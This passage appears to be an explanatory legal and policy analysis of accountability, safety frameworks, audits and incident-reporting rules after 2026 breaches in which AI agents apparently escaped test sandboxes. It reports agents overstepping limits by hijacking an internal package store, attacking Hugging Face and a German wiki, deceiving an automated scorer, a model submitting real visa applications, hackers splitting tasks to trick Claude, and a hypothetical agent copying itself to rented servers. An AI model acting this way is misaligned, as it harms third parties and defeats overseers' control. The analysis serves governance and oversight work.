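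Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, points out that a model is also shaped by the people who produced its training data, ranked its answers, wrote its guiding principles and set its safety thresholds. Singhal argues that when we call a model rogue, we attribute a failure of human foresight to the machine. But responsibility cannot usefully be traced back to every contributor, since someone whose forum post ended up in a training set could neither foresee nor prevent a break-in. Singhal accepts that people should answer according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene, which in practice leads back to the company.

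In November 2026, alongside a report from Princeton University, Nguyen and colleagues objected to the "rogue agent" framing. They prefer the term "AI model hazards", by which they mean conventional failures of technical and operational safeguards. On this view, the breach was a fairly ordinary corporate failure, and the question of who is liable seems new only if an investigator starts with the model. They warn that starting there risks "building the company's defense for it". A commentator in Fortune similarly calls talk of "going rogue" convenient for AI companies.

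Experiments give some support to this worry. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a separate group at the University of Maryland and the University of Missouri–Kansas City (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues) asked 199 American mock jurors to divide the fault for accidental harms involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping that used voice cloning. About 36% assigned part of the fault to the AI system. The researchers then told participants that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user instead of the company in 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation. The participants answered online and did not deliberate as a jury would.

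*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) is more reassuring, because its participants still held developers causally responsible even when they saw the AI as the main cause. The results are compatible, since people may keep blaming the developer while assigning part of the AI's share of the blame to someone else.

Nguyen and colleagues at Princeton go too far when they describe a model's outputs as simply the result of human decisions. Nobody at OpenAI planned the message board, and when Anthropic put different models in the same simulation, some behaved much worse than others. Investigators need to study the model to learn what to fix. But a model's tendencies are also the developer's work, so if investigators find that the model misbehaved, they should ask how it was trained.

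### "Every major AI lab"

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging it had tested its technology without adequate safeguards and monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab".

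The factual part of this reply is well supported. Marius Hobbhahn, of Apollo Research, told Scientific American that similar behaviour at several developers suggests a problem that is hard to fix, rather than a quirk of one company's training. He said developers have multibillion-dollar incentives to solve it and still cannot. The agents' behaviour is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI trained its models unusually badly. The reply is also a fair argument for investigating the other companies.

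Other laboratories' having the same problem does not excuse how OpenAI handled it. If every laboratory had identified the danger, OpenAI had too, and it should have prepared for it. A shared problem also cannot justify OpenAI's own decisions, such as restarting the tests on 7 July or leaving them without the monitors that it used elsewhere. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports California's allegation that the company told investigators of over 80 occasions when agents escaped its control in tests, after telling the public of only 27. If that is true, other laboratories' difficulties do not explain the difference.

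American courts have also long refused to treat common practice as a complete defence. In *T. J. Hooper* (1932), a court held tugboat owners liable for losses in a storm because their boats lacked working radios, even though most of the industry did not yet supply them.

### The developer's own tests and its users

How much responsibility falls to others depends on how the breach happened. In its own tests, a company is usually developer, deployer and user at once, so it is responsible for nearly everything. Suppliers may share the fault, as Irregular did in Anthropic's case. But a business that has lost its records should not have to work out which company misunderstood the other. It can hold the developer to account, and the developer can pursue its supplier under their contract. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute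 says that several members of the European Parliament see gaps in Europeans' legal protection against such tests.

Users who deliberately try to defeat safeguards bear more of the responsibility. According to Tech Policy Press, Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that state-sponsored hackers had used Claude in an attack. They split it into innocent-looking tasks and told the model it was working for a legitimate security firm. The hackers bear the main responsibility because they intended the harm, but Anthropic still had to answer for why the trick worked and how quickly its monitoring caught them. A developer bears more responsibility if the trick was already well known, or if staff had flagged the account and left it open.

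A user who makes a harmless request is less responsible if the AI system breaks in somewhere to fulfil it. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) borrows a principle from the law on human agents, under which someone who delegates a task remains responsible for foreseeable actions. A security tester who launches a hacking agent without restricting its targets should foresee an attack on the wrong one, but an office worker who asks an assistant to tidy a calendar should not have to foresee a break-in.

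Sometimes the person instructing an agent does not own it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes such a case and leaves open whether the owner, the requester or the deploying organisation should be accountable. The deploying organisation often seems the best candidate, since it can decide whose requests the agent will accept.

### Deployers

A deployer normally answers for what its system tells its own customers. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada denied liability for the answer. The tribunal said the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate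 legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The outcome fits Calabresi's principle, because an airline knows its own refund policy and can check the chatbot's answers against it. The case is a limited precedent, because it was a small claim and the ruling binds no other court. The tribunal also did not have to consider the chatbot's developer, and the chatbot gave a wrong answer without breaching any safeguard.

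A deployer's responsibility increases if it removes safeguards, for example by switching off a filter or giving an agent passwords against the developer's advice. The developer should still answer for defects it concealed, misleading instructions and dangerous default settings. A Colorado law of 2026, which Nguyen, Xu and colleagues describe, likewise divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault in certain discrimination cases.

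Companies can also divide the risk by contract. Norhashim reports that banks negotiate specific terms with developers because the banks are directly liable for failures in their AI systems. Smaller customers may have to accept a developer's standard terms, and an injured third party has not agreed to any terms. A contract can settle which company finally pays, but it should not determine whom the injured party can hold accountable.

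### Modified open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. NTIA noted in 2024 that open weights let less wealthy researchers take part and let users keep their data private, but that they could also lead to harm through misuse or unclear accountability. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot watch how they use it, close an account or recall a dangerous version.

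After a developer releases a model's weights, someone else might retrain the model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, and then share the result. That person becomes the developer of the modified version and should answer for removing the safeguards. The original developer should still answer for releasing the weights, a decision it cannot undo. If it knew that others could easily remove the refusals, it cannot cite those refusals to justify the release.

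Participants in the Singapore roundtable compared open developers to universities, which are not held responsible for what their graduates do. The analogy is seriously flawed because a victim can sue a graduate but not a model. The participants also suggested that openness might reduce a developer's liability, because others can obtain the information they need. This argument is fair where the developer publishes its training data and test results. Others can learn much less from the weights alone, for the reason Matthias gave about neural networks.

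In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed its breach at about the same time as a coalition of technology companies published a letter supporting powerful open-weight models. *The Agents are Escaping*, a newsletter article from Free Systems, sees a contradiction between the two events, since someone will have to be liable when agents cause damage. Liability is hardest to assign when whoever modified the model is anonymous or has no money. Kolt's criterion of resources could then make the original developer pay for damage from changes it did not make and could not stop. If that happened every time, few companies would release weights. Limiting the original developer's responsibility to the release decision seems fairer, though it would leave some victims uncompensated.

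### Reversing the burden of proof

An injured party normally has to show that a particular company's system caused the harm, which is difficult when the company holds the evidence. Singhal proposes reversing this burden of proof for closed developers, those that do not open their practices to outside scrutiny. A closed developer would be legally responsible for every reported effect of its model unless it could show that the model was not the cause. A developer that registered its training and operating practices with a public authority would instead be assessed against a recognised standard.

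The proposal is attractive because it would make the party with the records produce them, which matters when victims may have noticed nothing, as happened with Anthropic's tests. But it is too broad. A developer can search its logs for an intrusion on a given date, but it may be unable to prove that none of its models contributed to a stranger's bad investment. "Every effect" would also include what a criminal did after defeating good safeguards, and people could easily file unfounded reports. Registration would not show that a company's test environments were secure. Singhal accepts that the scheme would slow development.

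A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. Once the injured party had produced some evidence linking a developer's system to the harm, the developer would have to disclose its records or have the point decided against it.

### Agents without an owner

California knew whom to sue because the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI. In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, Lopez (2026), the founder of the AI Rights Institute, considers an agent that belongs to nobody. This hypothetical agent, called Lucy, moves money into a wallet only it controls, copies itself to a rented server and keeps operating on its own. Nobody has documented such an agent, but Lopez thinks current technology would permit one and calls for a credit system for AI agents.

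A more ambitious solution would be to give such agents legal status, so that they could hold property and pay damages from it. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", but the Commission never proposed it. Companies are legal persons too, but they have directors whom a court can question. An agent could leave its debts with an abandoned copy of itself. Worse, a developer could release an agent with almost no money and tell victims to claim against the agent. Kolt quotes a related objection from the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who thinks applying the law on human agents to highly autonomous AI is unhelpful because that law presumes that the AI system can bear responsibility.

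Tracing agents looks more promising than granting them a status. In November 2026 the Linux Foundation launched the Agent Name Service, a project that Lopez compares to the system of domain names and certificates that people use to check who is behind a website. An escaped agent might never register, but somebody launched Lucy, somebody trained its model, and the company renting out the server can switch it off.

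## Duties before a breach: safety plans, release thresholds and audits

Most of the duties that apply before a breach depend on a safety framework, which is a developer's published plan for measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding which safeguards those capabilities require. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Several laws now require large developers to have such a framework, and from 2028 Illinois will also require them to hire outside auditors. It is less certain whether these duties apply to models that are still being tested or that never leave the company.

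### How a framework creates accountability

A safety framework starts with a capability threshold, a description of something a model could do that would make it much more dangerous. One example is breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help. The developer then commits to specific safeguards for any model that crosses the threshold, such as tightening security or delaying release until the model's filters are good enough. Once the framework is public, customers, journalists and regulators can compare the developer's conduct with its promises.

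The framework gives what Bovens calls a forum the standard it needs to judge a developer. Critics who think a developer released a model too early can ask whether the model crossed the threshold and whether the developer had the promised safeguards in place.

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that a developer's own standards can stop a release. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped its plan to release the model in October 2026. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Giving up a planned release is expensive, so the decision is reasonable evidence that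 OpenAI takes its tests seriously. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results. If it had judged them more generously, outsiders might have learned only that a new model was available.

Anthropic, by contrast, removed a standard in February 2026, when it dropped its commitments to pause whether or not its competitors did. There is a serious argument for this change, since a pause by one company may achieve little if less careful rivals carry on. But a promise to stop only when rivals stop gives a forum very little to enforce. Anthropic can still choose to pause, but critics can no longer accuse it of breaking its word if it does not. People noticed the withdrawal because the commitments had been published, but critics can now object only to the withdrawal itself. The organisers of a November statement against the company did so, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and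 Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

A developer may also rewrite its standard just as a model approaches it. OpenAI determined that a forthcoming system, Astra, might have reached a critical threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the company was rewriting its framework because models were approaching or reaching such thresholds. This could look like loosening limits that models were about to reach, but it could also be a sensible update, since most of the document dated from 2023 and OpenAI was tightening its practices at the same time. It had paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold. Outsiders need both versions of the framework to check whether the new one permits anything the old one would have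 stopped, so both should be public.

### The danger of the test itself

The strongest safeguards may start to apply only after the riskiest test is over, a weakness that the breaches of 2026 exposed and that better-drafted thresholds would not fix. A developer has to test a model to find out whether it has crossed a threshold, and testing its hacking ability can mean switching off the filters and telling it to attack something. Anthropic's pause commitments were still in place in January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real systems during a test, but they made no difference because the failure lay in how the company had set up the test.

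For this reason the law firm HSF Kramer, in *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), treats an evaluation as a risky activity in its own right. It advises developers to decide who may authorise weaker safeguards, how staff will check the containment, monitor the test and escalate problems, and what evidence they will keep. The advice is ordinary, but it fits the failures at both companies well. OpenAI now says it will introduce security and alignment safeguards earlier in development, according to Axios.

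### Turning the plan into a legal duty

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with its own safety framework. A developer that doesn't follow its framework breaks the law even if nobody is harmed. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

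The framework duties apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller developers of such models have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about each model they release. A computing threshold is easy to apply, but it can miss a dangerous model that a company trained efficiently. California's legislators seem to have anticipated this, since they told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions each year, starting by January 2027.

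A framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten matters, including its danger thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risk that a model in internal use will get around oversight. This wording is loose enough that a company might well comply by writing that it rarely uses outside assessors. The company can also change the framework, even to withdraw a commitment as Anthropic did, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

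The framework also only has to cover catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Hugging Face breach fell far short of that threshold. The framework is still relevant to smaller breaches, because the law's list of dangers includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the safeguards against a catastrophic escape are largely the same as those against a minor one.

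New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. It requires more precision, since developers must describe their measures "in detail", and it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and the legislature removed the ban during negotiations, so the final law sets no state standard for release and leaves that judgment to the developer.

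The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, whatever the company's revenue. A code of practice explains how to meet those duties. Signing it is voluntary, but the Commission accepts the code as an adequate way to show compliance, as the law firm act legal notes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed.

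Signatories to the code undertake to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, according to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025). This commitment goes further than the state laws and could stop a training run as well as a release. But signatories still judge themselves by criteria they write. Unlike under the state laws, they must send their frameworks and a report on each model to the AI Office, which can question them.

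| | Who is covered | What the developer publishes | Outside check | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; framework duties only above $500 million in revenue | Framework; report on each new model at release | No compulsory audit | Framework must cover it; the state receives summaries of risk assessments |
| New York, RAISE Act | Models above 10²⁶ operations; revenue above $500 million | Detailed framework; report on each new model at release | Oversight office, no compulsory audit | Framework must cover it |
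| Illinois, SB 315 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; framework and audit duties only above $500 million in revenue | Framework; report on each new model at release; redacted audit report | Independent audit every year from 2028 | Framework must cover it; the state receives summaries of risk assessments |
| EU, AI Act and code | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where needed to manage risk | AI Office; outside evaluators test models, with exceptions | Disputed |

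### Audits

Illinois is the first state to require an outside check on whether developers keep their promises. The governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), describes the law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. Some duties begin in January 2027, but the framework and audit requirements start in January 2028.

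Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the developer must each year hire an independent auditor with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor examines whether the developer has met its obligations under the Act and whether its internal controls are adequate to ensure compliance. The audit report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years.

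The Act also sets rules on the auditor's access, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). How useful the audits are will depend on how generously developers and auditors interpret those rules. To judge compliance, an auditor would need the unredacted framework, the risk assessments behind the published summaries and records of what staff did when a test went wrong. California, by contrast, does not require a developer to show an auditor anything, only to describe how it uses outside assessors and, when it releases a model, to say how far they were involved.

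If a competent auditor had visited OpenAI in the spring of 2026, they could have discovered that the company's reasoning monitors did not cover its hacking tests and that staff had no clear rule on who could stop a run. Whether these gaps counted as deviations would have depended on what OpenAI's framework promised. A compliance audit can catch a company breaking its own rules, but a company with weak rules may pass. A yearly audit would also miss a test that staff set up and finished between visits.

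Auditor independence is another difficulty, because the company chooses its auditor and may prefer a lenient one. Publishing the audit report helps, since a careless auditor then risks its reputation, but redactions could hide the most useful details.

Illinois's audits may still have effects well beyond the state. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three state laws are already a national standard in practice, because developers run the same models across the country. Elsewhere, outside checking is rare. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information available by the end of August. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in verification, compliance and accountability. The assessment measures arrangements on paper, so it cannot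 show how well they work.

### Federal review before release

The US government has so far preferred voluntary review. In an executive order signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to design, by August, a way for developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. According to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), the government would have access for up to 30 days before a model goes to "trusted partners", selected organisations that receive it ahead of other customers.

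The order does not define which models it covers. Officials will decide using a classified benchmark of hacking ability, so a developer may have to ask whether its model is covered. Measuring what a model can do is arguably better than counting the operations used to train it, but outsiders cannot check a secret threshold. The order also expressly rules out any compulsory licence or clearance. Officials can test a model and question its developer, but the developer can decline to take part.

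Some members of Congress want compulsory checks on the most powerful models. Shortly before OpenAI disclosed the breach, Senator Mark Warner proposed that developers submit these models to the National Security Agency for testing before release. Days after the disclosure, six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Under their proposal, the Department of Commerce would accredit the auditors and create a position to oversee AI security. Accreditation would partly answer the worry about lenient auditors, since an auditor that passed every developer could lose it. Auditors could also look for weaknesses that the developer's own framework missed.

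A review tied to release would not have prevented the breaches of 2026, which happened during developers' own tests. OpenAI's research model had no release date from which to set a review deadline. Federal agencies have begun to address this earlier stage. In October 2026, the National Security Agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, issued voluntary guidance on how developers can plan for incidents during training and handle them when they happen, as Hoefer (2026) notes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

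### Models still in testing: the state laws

A test can affect outsiders even without anything like a break-in. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. A framework built around catastrophic capabilities would probably not have included special safeguards for form-filling.

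The state laws cover the testing stage, at least in principle. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing and storing a model as well as from releasing it. But the public learns much less about this stage, because a developer publishes its report on a model only when it deploys the model, and giving a model to an outside firm mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. For internal use, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These summaries are exempt from the public records law. Illinois will require similar ones, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

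Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that if a developer has to report only when it carries out a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum for assessments, it has a reason to do fewer or less rigorous ones. They also object to limits in some state laws on sharing the contents of assessment summaries, because a state emergency office may be the first public body to learn of a dangerous internal model but lack the expertise and authority to respond. They favour regular reports on non-public models, with minimum requirements and protection for confidential information. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, likewise argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view.

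### Models still in testing: the EU exemption

The AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the rules. Trying out a recruitment tool on real job applicants would be an example. A test in which an agent leaves its sandbox and attacks a third party's servers is harder to classify, because the developer intended the test to stay in the laboratory.

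On a narrow reading of the Act, the escape does not change OpenAI's duties, because those depend on the developer's purpose and OpenAI was running a test. Küsters sets out the elements of this view in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*: the exemption covers testing before a model reaches the market, while the duty to report serious incidents relates to market access. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, similarly states that a model used solely for research, development or prototyping before release does not count as a general-purpose model under the Act.

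Others think a developer loses the exemption once its agent operates on real systems. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said it would need updating if the exemption were as broad as the narrow reading implies. The Commission told MLex that internal use, including tests like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Lagodinsky replied that this did not give companies enough legal certainty.

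The narrow reading fits the definition of real-world testing better, since nobody at OpenAI was conducting a trial on Hugging Face. Uuk's position fits the purpose of the law, but if the escape itself brings a model under the Act, the developer's duty to assess the risks and prepare safeguards begins too late to be fulfilled. An escape could sensibly trigger a duty to report, but a duty to plan has to begin before anybody knows whether the model will escape.

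The rule on models that never leave the company has a similar problem. The law firm Weil explains in *Are you a GPAI model provider* that the Act generally does not cover a model used only internally if it is not essential to a product or service and does not affect individuals' rights. An agent that copied people's private data might affect their rights and so bring the model under the Act, but again the developer would find out only afterwards.

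Apollo Research reads the Act as applying from the start of internal use, which would give companies a boundary they could identify in advance. Pistillo bases this reading on the Act's reference to a system that a provider supplies "for own use in the Union", which could describe a developer giving a system to its own staff. A system that existed solely for scientific research would remain exempt. Andrš also warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. But the words "in the Union" make it unclear whether the Act covers a Californian company that uses a system only at its American offices. Pistillo suggests that it might still apply in such cases, because it also covers some systems whose output people use in the EU.

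A developer may still have duties before it launches a model. Pistillo distinguishes a model that never leaves the company from one the Act already covers, for which the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks extends back into development. A developer preparing a model for sale may therefore have to manage its risks during testing, while a developer that keeps a more dangerous model to itself may argue that it has no duties under the Act.

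The EU AI Act could treat two similar breaches differently. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's July breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI sells one of the models involved in the July breach, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attack had come only from the internal research model, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that the Act did not apply.

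In a later breach, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, and outside researchers discovered the takeover. OpenAI filed an incident report with the EU, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Neither the company nor the Commission has said publicly whether those agents fell outside the Act because their model was not on the market.

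## The duty to report a breach: what triggers it and how fast

A developer may have to report a safeguard breach to a public authority, which might otherwise never learn that there is anything to investigate. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, identifies seven choices in the design of any reporting system, including who reports to whom, whether harm must already have occurred, and what happens after the report. California and the EU have made very different choices, and New York will combine California's definition with a much shorter deadline.

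### Definitions and deadlines

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents", three of which involve actual harm. New York's RAISE Act repeats the list word for word, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) sets out the Act's reporting deadlines. The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. The code of practice, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, specifies that deadline in days.

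| Rule | Reportable incident | Clock starts when the developer | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", if death or injury results; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised; a developer's loss of control over a frontier model, if someone dies or is physically injured; or a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to defeat its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Discovers the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
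| California, imminent danger | A critical safety incident that "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury" | Discovers the danger | 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same four kinds | Determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough for a reasonable belief | 72 hours (24 for imminent danger) | Office in the Department of Financial Services (a suitable authority for imminent danger) |
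| EU code | "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure" | Becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| EU code | "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks" | As above | 5 days | As above |
| EU code | "a death of a person" | As above | 10 days | As above |
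| EU code | "serious harm to a person's health", "serious harm to property or the environment", or an infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights | As above | 15 days | As above |

When the reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. California's wording leaves open whether a developer has "discovered" an incident if it knows the facts but has not concluded that they meet the definition. New York's law largely avoids this problem, because its 72 hours can also start when the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The EU code likewise requires a company to report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the event.

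A Californian report can be very short. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event was connected with internal use. New York will require the same four items. In both states the developer may correct its report later but does not have to.

The EU code requires much more than California's rule, which a developer could satisfy with a paragraph that never explains why its safeguards failed. Under the code, the first report must cover the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement and the company's response, although the company can mark details as not yet known. The company must then send updates every four weeks and, within 60 days of resolving the incident, a final report that analyses the root cause. These reports give a regulator an account it can question.

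None of these reports automatically becomes public. California exempts them from its public records law, although the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may pass them to legislators, the governor, federal officials or other state agencies. New York's office may share them with other government bodies. California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but there is no equivalent rule for AI, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out. Congress has passed no reporting law, and according to Axios' *Scoop*, the White House's framework for frontier models has no process for public incident reports.

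### The July breach as an example

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives three dates that could plausibly have started a reporting period. On 27 June, on-call staff traced a security alert to agents moving through the research network. On 5 July, responders discovered the administrator-level takeover of Artifactory, the package store. On 20 July, OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

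The table below shows when each deadline would have expired if the rule had applied. It marks the deadlines that fell before 11 July, when the agents began attacking Hugging Face. The New York row is hypothetical because the RAISE Act is not yet in force.

| Rule | Clock starts 27 June | Clock starts 5 July | Clock starts 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 15 days | 12 July | 20 July | 4 August |
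| California, 24 hours (imminent danger) | 28 June (before) | 6 July (before) | 21 July |
| New York, 72 hours (hypothetical) | 30 June (before) | 8 July (before) | 23 July |
| EU code, 2 days (critical infrastructure) | 29 June (before) | 7 July (before) | 22 July |
| EU code, 5 days (cybersecurity breach) | 2 July (before) | 10 July (before) | 25 July |
| EU code, 10 days (death) | 7 July (before) | 15 July | 30 July |
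| EU code, 15 days (other serious harm) | 12 July | 20 July | 4 August |

The most relevant deadlines are California's 15 days, New York's 72 hours and the EU's five days. The rows for imminent danger, critical infrastructure and death are only for comparison, since nothing OpenAI has disclosed suggests that the agents threatened anyone's life or irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

If the deadlines had run from 27 June, New York's and the EU's would have expired before OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July. California's would have expired on 12 July, when the agents had already been attacking Hugging Face for a day. If they had run from 5 July, New York's would have expired the day after the restart, and the EU's on 10 July, the day an agent found the Hugging Face credentials. No deadline running from 20 July could have helped Hugging Face, which had ended the intrusion a week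 earlier. The 23 days between the first and last of these starting dates are longer than any of the deadlines, so a dispute about when OpenAI knew enough would matter more than the choice between a three-day and a 15-day deadline.

The duty to report is better dated from 5 July, by which time the company had confirmed a serious compromise. It arguably began on 27 June, when staff already knew that agents were responsible for unauthorised movement inside OpenAI's own network, but they had not yet found the takeover of Artifactory.

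Even a report filed on time might not have stopped the attack. No official could have known that Hugging Face would be the target, and a report that reached Brussels on a Friday would have left the AI Office a few hours to react. Preparing the report might have helped more. Anyone who had to describe the events that led to the Artifactory takeover would have had good reason to ask what colleagues had seen in June, though California's short form would have created less pressure to ask.

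### Whether OpenAI had to report it

SB 53's reporting deadline applies only to events that meet its definition of a reportable incident, and the July breach probably did not. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, which rules out the categories for stolen model weights and loss of control. The harm was also far too small to count as a catastrophic risk that had materialised.

The category for deceptive models comes closest to applying. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but this reading seems too broad, because the exclusion covers tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking.

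A better reason for doubt is that neither METR nor OpenAI found much sign that the agents were trying to deceive people, as opposed to the automated scorer. California could argue that the scorer was part of OpenAI's monitoring, but it would also have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. That is arguable when hundreds of agents with hacking skills reach the open internet, but OpenAI would have a reasonable case that it did not have to report.

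The RAISE Act would have produced the same result. The New York State Senate's text uses the same definition, so the 72-hour deadline would never have started to run. Axios also concludes that the state laws do not cover the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI contacted law enforcement and other authorities, according to a company statement to Bloomberg cited by KQED, but the company could choose what to tell them.

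The EU code fits the breach much better. An attack on another company's production servers is a serious cybersecurity breach on any ordinary reading, and the code does not require that anyone be injured. The Act's research exemption may apply, though. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the attack.

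A mismatch between the code and the Act raises another doubt. The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), covers harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, and property or the environment, but does not mention cybersecurity. The code gives the Act's definitions priority, so a developer could argue that an intrusion is reportable only if it also causes one of the listed harms.

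That argument would be fairly weak for the attack on Hugging Face. The agents altered a private code repository, and the company found that they had accessed five customer datasets, as Xinhua reports. The argument would be stronger for the takeover of Artifactory, where the known damage was to OpenAI's own systems. The five-day deadline that fell on 10 July is therefore the least certain of the EU dates, although it is the one that might have helped.

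### Over 80 incidents and 27 disclosures

California says in its lawsuit that OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had made only 27 public, according to Xinhua. If both figures are right, more than 50 incidents were unknown to the public.

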